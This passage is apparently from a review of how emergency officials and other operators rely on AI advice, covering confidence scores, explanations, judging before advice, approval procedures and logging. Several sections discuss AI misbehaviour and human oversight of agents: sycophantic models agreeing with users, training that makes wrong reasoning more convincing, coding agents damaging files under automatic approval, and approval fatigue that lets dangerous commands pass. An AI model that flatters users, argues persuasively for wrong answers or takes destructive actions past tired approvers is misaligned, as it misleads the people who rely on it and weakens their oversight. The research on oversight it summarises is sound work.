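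Forecasters can learn more about a model by using it alongside their existing ones over a long period. *AICON* (2026), a paper on a German AI weather model, reports that forecasters have been doing this since September 2025 and calls such evaluation essential before full use.

*Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports on workshops and interviews that the US organisation Aspen Digital held with 49 people from 37 organisations. Officials named public information and warning as critical to their work more often than any other function. But when participants discussed where AI could help, they most often valued uses that would help them understand a situation, such as predicting a disaster's effects and combining reports.

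For public warnings, participants mainly wanted AI to draft, shorten and translate messages. One city is building dispatch software that would send notifications automatically once a person approved them. Participants worried about accuracy, and some feared that inexperienced staff would not catch an AI's mistakes. They also feared misreading the important signs in a mass of data and, as a result, failing to act or taking the wrong action.

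These participants had joined a project to promote responsible use of AI, so they may be more favourable to it than their colleagues. Their caution about warnings is still understandable given their resources. Greenberg and Anderson cite research showing that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee. An agency that small may have no second person to check an alert, which was one of the safeguards missing in Hawaii.

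### Three reasons to reject an alert

Suppose the AI puts the chance that gas will reach a district at 40% and recommends an alert. Three officers in the same position could all reject it for different reasons:

| Reason for rejecting | Officer's estimate of the chance of gas | Threshold she applies | What might change her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doubts the forecast | 5% | 10% | A gas reading that supports the AI |
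| The recommended action is itself dangerous | 40% | 50% | A safer instruction |
| She fears blame for a needless alert | 40% | 60% | Protection from unfair blame |

Only the officer who doubts the forecast distrusts the AI's prediction. She may have good reason, for example if a crew in the district has just reported that the wind has turned.

The officer with the 50% threshold believes the forecast, but the AI has recommended evacuating a hospital. Moving patients could kill some of them, and she considers a needless evacuation as harmful as a missed one, so her threshold is justified. Persuading her to trust the forecast more would not and should not change her mind. She might readily approve a message telling the same hospital to close its windows.

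The officer in the earlier example who fears blame also believes the forecast. Her threshold is 60% because of what she personally stands to lose, although she knows that 10% would be best for the town.

The three rejections would look identical in a log. To tell them apart, a researcher could ask each officer how likely she thought the gas was, and what probability she would want a colleague to require before sending the same alert. The officer who fears blame would name a lower probability for her colleague than she required herself, if she was aware of the difference and willing to admit it.

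The AI's recommendation also depends on someone's judgment of how bad each kind of error is. The system in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer* uses thresholds that treat missed dangers as worse than false alarms. An officer who agrees with the system about the gas can therefore still disagree about whether to issue an alert. Agencies have to make the same choice in their own procedures. Lim and colleagues report that since 2012 the NWS has put more emphasis on avoiding false tornado alarms. The share of its warnings that are false alarms has fallen, but so have the share of tornadoes it warns about and the time people have to prepare. An NWS forecaster who rejected an AI's recommended warning might simply be following this policy.

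A threshold that seems justified can also rest on a mistake. In October 2017, wildfires reached Sonoma County, California, at night and killed more than 20 people. Officials sent warnings to residents who had signed up for them, but they did not use the system that can send an alert to every compatible phone in an area. A review by California's emergency services office found that the county had ruled out using that system before the fires, partly because county managers had an outdated understanding of what it could do. They worried that an alert would reach people far outside the danger area and cause needless evacuations. No AI was involved, and a better fire forecast alone would not have removed this objection, because the managers needed accurate information about the alert system.

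Fear of blame can also make people accept advice they doubt. In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, 21 of the 65 radiologists felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI, and one wrote that it could "frame" them. A radiologist who gives in to a false alarm may lose only the time for a second look or a consultation, but an officer who gives in to one sends a whole district indoors, and everyone there will know about it. No published study appears to have measured whether officials who receive an AI's recommendation to warn the public are more afraid of being blamed for overriding it or for issuing a false alarm.

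## How the AI states its advice: confidence, explanations and limits

An AI can recommend the ring road with only an arrow on the map, or it can add a confidence percentage, a paragraph of reasons or a warning that its traffic data are old. These additions affect how often people accept the advice. Some help people notice the AI's mistakes, while others make those mistakes more convincing.

### Calibration and separation

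An AI's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. For example, when a calibrated AI gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. Trust calibration, by contrast, concerns the operator's attitude toward the AI.

Calibrated confidence doesn't always help an operator decide which advice to accept. Suppose two routing systems are each right on 60 of 100 routes. The first states a confidence of 60% every time. The second states 90% on 50 routes, of which 45 are right, and 30% on the other 50, of which 15 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. In the earlier route example, accepting right advice gained 6 points and accepting wrong advice lost 4, so the acceptance threshold was 40%. The officer should therefore accept every route from the first system, which earns her 200 points, but only the 90% routes from the second, which earns her 250.

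The second system's scores help because they separate right advice from wrong and fall on both sides of her threshold. If the same scores came with alerts, they would not change her decision, because the threshold for alerts was 10% and she should accept advice scored at 30% as well as advice scored at 90%.

Confidence scores can also distinguish right answers from wrong ones and still be badly calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who states 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. A person who took these numbers literally would accept every wrong answer, even though anyone who knew the pattern could pick them all out.

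Engineers can often repair calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, but better separation usually requires a change to the model or its training, according to Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*. They measure separation as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. This is 0.5 if the scores carry no information and 1 if they separate perfectly. They also derive how often a person would be right if she used the scores as well as possible:

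accuracy = h × [θ × Φ(r) + (1 − θ) × Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = (logit h − logit θ) / d − d / 2

h is her chance of being right, θ is the AI's, and logit p means log(p / (1 − p)). d is the difference between the AI's average confidence when it is right and when it is wrong, measured in standard deviations on the logit scale, and Φ(x) is the area under the normal curve to the left of x. The first term of the sum covers cases where she keeps her own answer, and the second covers cases where she takes the AI's.

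If the officer and the AI are each right 70% of the time, a d of 1 raises her accuracy to 78%, and a d of 2 raises it to 84%. An AI that is right only 60% of the time but has a d of 2 would raise her accuracy to 81%, so it would be a better adviser than the 70% accurate AI with a d of 1.

Li and Steyvers confirmed this reversal with 110 people, who each watched 100 animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours had the most dots. They answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer.

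| AI's accuracy | Separation | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The least accurate of the five AIs helped people more than three of the others did. Participants saw the right answer after every animation, so they could learn how to interpret the scores, which is harder without such feedback.

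### Accurate labels that did not help

Confidence information may add little if people can already judge much of the advice themselves. In Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. An automated adviser recommended the better vehicle 75% of the time. About half the students also saw each recommendation labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers explained that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the adviser's actual accuracy matched both figures exactly.

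Students used the labels, accepting more advice, both right and wrong, when the adviser was highly confident. They accepted 91% of right advice and rejected 64% of wrong advice when it was highly confident, compared with 87% and 74% when it was somewhat confident. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right advice from wrong, hardly differed between the two labels, and it was almost the same in the group that saw labels (1.98) as in the group that didn't (1.99).

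Students had little to gain from the labels. Both were above 50%, so neither was enough reason to reject the advice when the two kinds of mistake were equally bad. By signal detection theory, a student with a d′ of 2 would be right on about 87% of missions without the labels and about 89% if she used them perfectly. Caskade's confidence score had made no significant difference either.

### Overall accuracy and similar cases

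Developers often tell users how accurate a system is overall. That figure is the same for every recommendation, so it cannot help users tell which ones are wrong. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared it with more specific information. The study's 272 participants used details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. The AI was right about 32 of them.

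| What participants saw | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Someone who simply copied every prediction would have scored 80%.

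The researchers produced the figure for similar people by training a second model, a decision tree, on the first model's mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups, and the display showed how often the AI had been right about each person's group. A participant might read that the AI was right 80% of the time overall and 82.5% of the time for people like this one.

The experiment could hardly show whether similar cases or ordinary confidence scores work better, because the researchers chose people for whom the two figures agreed on whether the AI was more or less reliable than usual. By design, both figures were reassuring on four of the AI's eight mistakes and gave reason for caution on the other four. On the first four, seeing either figure made participants more likely to accept the wrong prediction than seeing the prediction alone. The odds of accepting it were 2.8 times as high with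 confidence scores and 1.9 times as high with similar cases, but the difference between the two was not significant. On the other four, either figure made participants less likely to accept the prediction.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a later article about the same experiment, recommends showing doctors how an AI performed on similar cases and calls this information especially valuable when the AI is confident but wrong. The original results don't support that claim, because the information made people more likely to accept the AI's confident mistakes.

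Showing people similar cases may also help. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and colleagues on tables and on texts, in which people saw either similar cases or highlights of the details that had influenced the AI. Only the similar cases improved overall performance.

How much an officer can learn from similar cases depends on how many there are. A routing system may have thousands of past journeys, but a forecasting system may have only a handful of comparable chlorine releases. If the forecasting system was right about four of five, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 28% to over 99%. A display that showed only "80% on similar releases" would hide this uncertainty, so it should also give the number of cases.

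### Telling people about limits

A warning about an AI's weaknesses may have little effect if people cannot tell when it applies. In the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, participants received one of five introductions to the AI. The most basic had no examples. Three others showed predictions the AI was confident in, predictions it was unsure of, or one of each. The fifth also explained that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a great deal.

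This warning had a small and inconsistent effect. Compared with the basic introduction, it changed how well people's trust in individual assessments matched the AI's performance, but only on some measures. It didn't reliably change their answers on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers allowed for how trusting people were to begin with. Whether the examples showed the AI at its best or its worst didn't seem to matter.

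The set of 15 cases that participants saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well they calibrated their trust in individual assessments, and the introductions added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with the AI matters more than advance information. But part of the 31% probably comes from how calibration is calculated. The AI was right more often in some sets than in others, so people who gave identical ratings could be well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings.

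Participants did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned which assessments were right. The study measured their judgements of the AI, not whether they would have acted on its advice.

The warning was hard to use because the screen didn't show whether a slight rotation would have changed the AI's result for this photograph. A warning that the gas forecast is unreliable below a certain wind speed would be more useful to an officer, because she can check the wind.

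### Explanations for pictures and explanations for arguments

The same kind of explanation can be nearly useless on one task and very helpful on another. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues ran three experiments with science and engineering students. Two used Raven matrices, visual puzzles in which the solver picks the panel that completes a pattern.

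In the first, 27 students answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, and they could change their answer at each step. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%, but the explanation left it at 49%. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer but rose after the explanation.

The second experiment compared kinds of support. Twenty students worked without AI, and four groups of 20 saw one of the following:

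- the AI's answer alone
- the answer with a written explanation by a language model
- the answer with a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had influenced it
- the answer with the AI's probability for every option

Each student solved ten puzzles, and the AI was wrong on four of them. Cohen and colleagues define error recovery as the share of wrong predictions that a student rejected and replaced with the right answer. Error recovery was 16.2% with written explanations (13 of 80 opportunities) and 37.5% with probabilities (30 of 80), but the overall difference between the four AI groups was not quite statistically significant (p = .055). Accuracy in these groups ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%, also without significant differences, compared with 24.6% for students without AI.

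Even the gap in recovery may not be due to the form of support. The written explanations came with predictions from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from a network trained on these puzzles. The two groups therefore saw mistakes from different models, and one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

In the third experiment, 80 students answered verbal logic questions from the US law school admission test, with advice from ChatGPT-5 that was again right on six of ten questions.

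| Support | Accepted right predictions | Recovered from wrong ones | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Human expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations had the lowest recovery rate on the puzzles but the highest here. Students who saw them were the only group to do better than the AI's own 60%, although they still corrected fewer than half of its mistakes. The paper prints identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error, but a lead of 17 percentage points in accuracy over the next best group is hard to dismiss.

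Cohen and colleagues conclude from this reversal that no single form of support suits every task. They suggest that students had to translate a written explanation of a puzzle back into shapes, whereas an explanation of a verbal argument is in the same form as the argument. The AI also often spread its probabilities over several options on the puzzles, but on the logic questions it was often almost certain of a wrong answer. Because the task, the AI model, the explanations and the probabilities all changed together, the experiments cannot show which one caused the reversal.

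### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

An explanation is most useful when it lets the operator check the answer with less effort than solving the problem herself. If the AI tells the officer that the ring road "offers the best balance of speed and safety", she has to work out the routes to know whether that is true, but if it tells her that the police closed the bridge at 14:05, she can confirm that with one radio call.

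Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested this difference. Participants checked facts that an AI had apparently extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, about 30% of which were wrong. Some had only the full article, some had the three most relevant paragraphs, and others had an explanation written by a language model. The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the facts about as accurately as those with the full article, but people with explanations missed more errors. The researchers had told the language model to justify every fact, right or wrong, so these explanations were closer to advocacy than to an honest check. For complicated facts, the full article may still be the safest choice.

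Other experiments also suggest that evidence helps people judge AI advice better than argument does. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations that let users open the steps of an analysis made a chatbot's correct claims seem more accurate and its incorrect claims less accurate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources and visible inconsistencies in the explanation were associated with less over-reliance.

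Explanations do not always do harm. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested two kinds in a fact-checking task, one that justified the AI's verdict and one that explained its uncertainty. According to the summary in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not increase over-reliance, and people often used the evidence to catch persuasive but misleading explanations.

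In half the missions of the uninhabited-vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students could check the advice against a graph of how the adviser had scored each vehicle. If the adviser had overlooked rain on the route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but was missing from the graph. The graph raised d′ from 1.81 to 2.15, mostly because students accepted more right advice. They rejected wrong advice about as often as without it.

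People might therefore use such information better if they had no recommendation to rely on. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this idea with 142 students on a similar task. Each student completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group saw no extra information, another saw the system's final scores for each vehicle, and a third also saw how the system had calculated them.

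Recommendations raised accuracy from 85% to 89%. Without a recommendation, students were slightly better at noticing errors in the extra information (94% compared with 93%), so they may have examined it a little more closely. But the extra information significantly improved their choice of vehicle only when a recommendation came with it. This counts against the idea that removing the recommendation would make people choose better. It doesn't establish that the information needs a recommendation to be useful, because the difference between its effects with and without one was not significant.

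*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues, contrary to some researchers, that an explanation can help even if it doesn't let people verify the answer, because it can still tell them when to use their own knowledge. For example, a note that the gas forecast often fails in light winds would not tell the officer whether this forecast is wrong, but it would be a good reason to rely more on what a crew can smell. Reasons can also persuade people when there is nothing to verify, as when analysts in Anthropic's trial sided with an AI agent on choices with two defensible options.

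### Fluency, hedging and agreement

Language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so people have one less sign to help them recognise a bad argument. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were right. The students were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. The difference is about four of 152 judgements, so it could easily be chance, but the reasoning clearly didn't help much.

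The researchers found that other language models' verdicts agreed moderately well with the students', so they used these models as stand-ins for human readers. They compared versions of one small model, Tulu3.1-8B, from different stages of its training, including a stage that pushes a model towards answers people prefer. When the stand-ins saw only the answers to school arithmetic problems, they accepted some wrong ones. When they also saw the reasoning, they caught 72% of these errors in the version from before that stage and 60% in the version from after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this stage had made the reasoning behind wrong answers sound more convincing.

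Adjusting the wording to match the model's actual confidence did not make the stand-ins any better at catching errors. New information did help. For mathematics, the model compared its solution with alternative solutions and pointed out inconsistencies, and for factual questions it included the results of an outside fact check. By the same reasoning, telling the officer that two of three weather models predict the gas will move east of the river would help more than adding "probably" to the gas forecast.

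Measures that make people more cautious can reduce over-reliance without improving their judgement. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reports that three interventions for users of language models all reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI inappropriately.

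Language models can also favour answers that match what the user already believes, a tendency called sycophancy, which Zhu and colleagues note from earlier research. No published experiment seems to have measured its effect on operators in an emergency, but an invented example shows why it matters. Suppose the officer is 70% sure of her choice between two roads. An AI that is right 80% of the time, and has not seen her choice, agrees with her in 80% of cases when she is right and 20% when she is wrong, so its agreement should raise her confidence to about 90%. If she tells a sycophantic AI her choice first, and it agrees in 90% of cases when she is right and 70% when she is wrong, its agreement should raise her confidence only to 75%, even though both systems would display the same answer.

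### Wording for a route, a measurement and an alert

Nobody appears to have tested these findings on emergency officers receiving all three kinds of advice. Most participants were students or online volunteers, so the wordings below are reasonable inferences to try in exercises.

| Advice | Hard to check | Easier to check |
|---|---|---|
| Route | "The ring road is the optimal route. Confidence: high." | "Ring road: 11 minutes, clean air. Bridge: 6 minutes, 3 of them in thin gas. Bridge status is 12 minutes old." |
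| Measurement | "The school car park is the most informative location." | "A reading at the school takes 10 minutes. If clear, the chance of gas there falls from 30% to 5%: hold the alert. If not, it rises to 79%: send it." |
| Alert | "Alert recommended. Confidence: 30%." | "Chance of gas reaching the district: 30% if the leak is fast, 5% if it is slow. Nobody has measured the leak." |

The better route message shows the officer the times and exposure the system used to choose a route, so she can disagree with how it weighed them. It also identifies the fact most likely to be out of date. A percentage would help only if it were labelled, for example as the chance that the ring road is passable, and if it varied between routes.

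When the AI recommends a measurement, the operator needs to know what she would do after each result. The better message tells her this, so she can reject the trip to take it if both results would lead to the same decision or if she cannot wait ten minutes.

A bare confidence score could do the most damage in the alert. "Confidence: 30%" sounds like a weak recommendation, but if it means a 30% chance of gas, it is three times the 10% threshold in the earlier example and a strong reason to send the alert. The better message states the chance of gas directly. It also shows that the recommendation depends on an assumption about the leak, since at 5% she should not send the alert. She might then ask the plant's engineers about the size of the split before she disputes the forecast.

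Messages like these take longer to read than an arrow and a percentage, which matters when three crews are on the radio. But more detail doesn't always slow people down. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, students who saw only the system's final scores took an average of 19.9 seconds to make a correct decision, while those who also saw how it had calculated them took 15.7. The fuller display used simple symbols, so students may not have had to work out the reasons themselves. Students with no extra information took only 14.2 seconds.

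## Designing the decision procedure for each kind of advice

Besides improving the wording of the AI's advice, an agency decides when the officer sees it, how many options she gets, who must approve an action and what the software records. These choices take up the officer's time or attention, and she has little of either during a release.

### Judging before the advice appears

If the officer has to name a road before she sees the AI's route, she cannot adopt its suggestion without thinking about the question. Designers call such a step a cognitive forcing function. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three of them. Its 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some designs immediately showed its suggestion with an explanation.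 In the three forcing designs, participants had to either answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

When the AI was wrong, participants chose its wrong ingredient 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once, and 48% of the time with a forcing step. They found the right ingredient in 8% of these cases without a forcing step and 27% with one, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. Over all the questions, however, accuracy was almost the same with a forcing step (57%) as without one (56%). These averages imply that when the AI was right, a forcing step lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67%. The steps seem to have made people warier of advice in general. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of judging first.

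Later results are mixed. Doctors who classified heart sounds before seeing an AI's advice were no better at resisting its errors. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce the AI's influence on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In a randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85% on diagnostic cases when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when it gave the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians without AI scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

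Judging before seeing the AI's advice probably helps most when operators have information the AI lacks, as with the pilots who remembered the other flights bound for Hamburg. If the AI has the same information and is usually better than the operators, judging first can do harm by attaching them to their own answers.

Asking operators for an answer before they see the advice also lets researchers see whether the advice changed anything, and it may reassure the people affected. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports vignette experiments in which diagnostic AI lowered trust in a medical decision, but less so when the clinician had judged the case before consulting it.

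### Advice only after a disagreement

A system can also withhold its advice unless the operator's answer differs from its own. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 86 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. Each participant judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with the AI's answer beside the photographs, and 40 in which they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They could then change their answer.

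| Final answers | Advice with every pair | Advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Wrong when the AI was right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 2.1% | 2.8% |

Participants were more accurate with either procedure than without advice, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Those using the second procedure saw advice on only about 15% of pairs, so they had far fewer messages to read. When advice contradicted them, they adopted it about 59% of the time if it was right and kept their own answer 84% of the time if it was wrong.

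Kokje and colleagues report that over-reliance fell from 2.1% of answers to 0.9%, but the two figures count different things. The 2.1% includes answers from people who would have made the AI's mistake without any advice, whereas the 0.9% excludes another 1.9% of answers that matched the AI's mistake from the start. When the AI was wrong, participants did significantly worse if they saw its advice only after a disagreement.

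The procedure cannot catch a mistake that the person and the AI share. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, found the same limit when another reader settled disagreements between an AI and a human. At the chemical release, the officer and the AI may both rely on the same faulty gas meter, and she would take the lack of a message as confirmation.

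Letting people ask for advice did not help either. In another of the face-matching experiments, 80 participants requested the AI's answer on 27% of pairs and were about as accurate as when they always saw it. They tended to follow advice they had asked for, whether it was right or wrong. They also made more mistakes on pairs where they had not asked and the AI was right.

### Several options instead of one answer

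Operators of the Dutch high-voltage grid choose from a list of plans. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe software that helps them prevent overloaded power lines by changing the connections inside substations. The first version covers nine substations and works as follows:

1. On the evening before, it calculates the power flows for the permitted arrangements of the substations throughout the next day, both with everything working and with one part of the grid out of service.
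2. It keeps arrangements that stay within safety limits for a long time.
3. It combines five objectives, such as low loads and little switching, using many random sets of weights, and finds the best plans for the day under each set.
4. It groups similar plans and selects good examples from each group, which leaves 20 to 30.
5. The operator compares them in a table that includes the highest load and the number of substations to switch at each time of day, then chooses one.

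A routing tool built like this would let the officer decide how to trade off driving time against exposure to gas, instead of fixing the trade-off in advance with the weight k.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) calls this approach "Evaluative AI", because the operator gets evidence for and against each option, and says it reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. The published evaluation, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025), did not test that claim. The researchers observed all eight senior operators who used the tool. The operators scored 90 out of 100 on a guided set of tasks, and their trust averaged 69. Three of them, two chosen because they had done well, rated the tool's usability at 92 and the workload at zero. The test included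 no poor suggestions from the AI and no comparison with a single recommendation, so it shows that the tool is easy to use but not that operators choose well with it.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues also note that operators cannot enter a plan of their own and compare it with the tool's. An officer who already has a road in mind might find such a comparison more useful than a third suggestion.

Extra options can distract as well as help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined cases in which people saw an AI's top two answers. Seeing both helped when it made the right answer easier to verify, but not when checking took too much effort or a wrong answer drew people away from careful reasoning. Grid operators have an evening to compare plans, but the officer has only minutes, so she can probably consider at most two or three roads.

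### Which actions need approval

An AI that can act as well as advise could update a crew's navigation or send an alert by itself. People who approve many requests stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue, so requiring a person to approve every step can be less safe than it seems. Most of the recent data on this problem come from software developers, whose AI agents ask permission to run commands and change files.

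Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests they push back when a question seems to deserve thought.

The company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% is hard to judge without knowing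 how many harmless commands the check would also have blocked. Anthropic, which sells the agent, does not report that number for this test.

People who carefully check one part of an AI's work may not check another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the share was still 61%. It was higher among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents than among those who did not (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for how much each developer used agents. Telling the officer that AI alerts can be wrong may therefore do little by itself.

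The approval requests are often inadequate too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of file-related incidents. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not explain what the action would do. A short command may run a long script that the user never sees. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that users may approve repeatedly out of habit or pressure to finish. A system that treats repeated approval as growing trust could therefore remove a safeguard because its users are tired.

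A common proposal is to ask people to approve only the actions that matter. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, sort actions by how easily people can undo them and how much damage they could do. The software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. They did not test whether people then review the remaining requests more carefully. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, uses a similar rule. By default, its agents may edit files in the user's own project without asking, but they need approval to submit a computing job, even if the user has turned off routine confirmations.

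*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends matching human approval to risk and reversibility, and relaxing it as an agent proves reliable. A fire service drives thousands of routes, so it could gather enough evidence to relax approval for route advice. An agency could hardly do the same for public alerts about major chemical releases. To be 95% confident that a system's error rate is below 1%, it would need about 300 independent cases without an error, far more releases than it will ever face.

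The proposal also needs a change before it suits warnings, because doing nothing until someone approves is itself risky when the danger is already spreading. Blocking a coding agent usually delays work by a few minutes, but blocking a gas alert may leave people in the gas.

### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the current design of AI agents damages the human judgement it depends on. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice people get at the work they must take over when it fails. An agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can follow, and its user must also pursue her own goal and answer requests for permission. She tires, falls back on shortcuts and gradually loses skill. If developers then train the agent on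 her approvals as signs of success, it may get better at producing summaries that tired people accept.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to follow a plan while the agent carries it out. They partly accept a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but hold that no display can make up for long shifts or lost expertise. They want employers to schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them practise without AI.

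Anthropic's results support one part of this argument, since testers did become less vigilant within a session. They also provide a reply to another part. The automated check showed no such decline, so machines could handle the repetitive approvals and leave people the few that need judgement. Mitchell and colleagues also propose automated checks, and disagree with this reply mainly about whether such checks are enough.

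Lack of practice is probably a greater danger for the officer than fatigue, because she will approve few alerts in her career. The evidence that using AI erodes skill comes from other kinds of work, and some of it is preliminary, but regular exercises without the AI would be worthwhile anyway because real cases are so rare.

### Who approves

Hawaii's false missile alert went out because one person could send it alone. Requiring a second person's approval guards against such a mistake but takes time. In the earlier example, the chance of gas is 30%, a needless alert does 1 unit of harm and a missed one does 9, so needless alerts do 0.7 units of harm on average. If waiting for approval lets a tenth of the preventable harm happen, the delay adds 0.3 × 9 × 0.1 = 0.27 units. To justify the delay, the second person would have to stop at least 39% of the needless alerts (0.27 / 0.7) without stopping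 any necessary ones.

During routine monitoring, only 16% of the earlier detector's alarms were true, so by the same calculation she needs to stop just 17% of the needless ones. This makes a second approval easier to justify on a routine day than after the tank has split. An agency could require it in both cases but let the officer proceed alone if nobody answers within a set time.

The second person is useful only if she can add something. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes how assumptions and doubts can disappear as an analysis passes from person to person, until the person who approves it has no basis for a challenge. The paper does not test this theory. For example, if the duty manager's phone shows only "30%, approve?" without the assumption of a fast leak, she cannot ask who measured the leak. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend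 that an approver have no stake in the answer, which would exclude a manager whose bonus depends on sending few needless alerts.

### What to log

In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. For the officer's system, a useful record would contain the advice, the age of its data, any choice she had already made, her decision and what happened afterwards.

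The buttons she gets determine how informative that record is. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that let people edit an action as well as approve or reject it. If the officer removes one district from an alert and sends the rest, a log with only "approve" and "reject" would record either full agreement or outright refusal. A short list of reasons to choose from, such as "already done", "facts out of date" and "disagree with the action", would have shown why the university's security analysts deleted many of the recommendations.

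Managers can also look for signs of inattention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, and planting known errors to see who catches them. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well. Planted errors belong in exercises, because a false recommendation during a real gas release could send a crew into the gas.

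### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the system's output, override or disregard it, and stay alert to automation bias. The article does not set an acceptable level of over-reliance or require agencies to have operators make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice.

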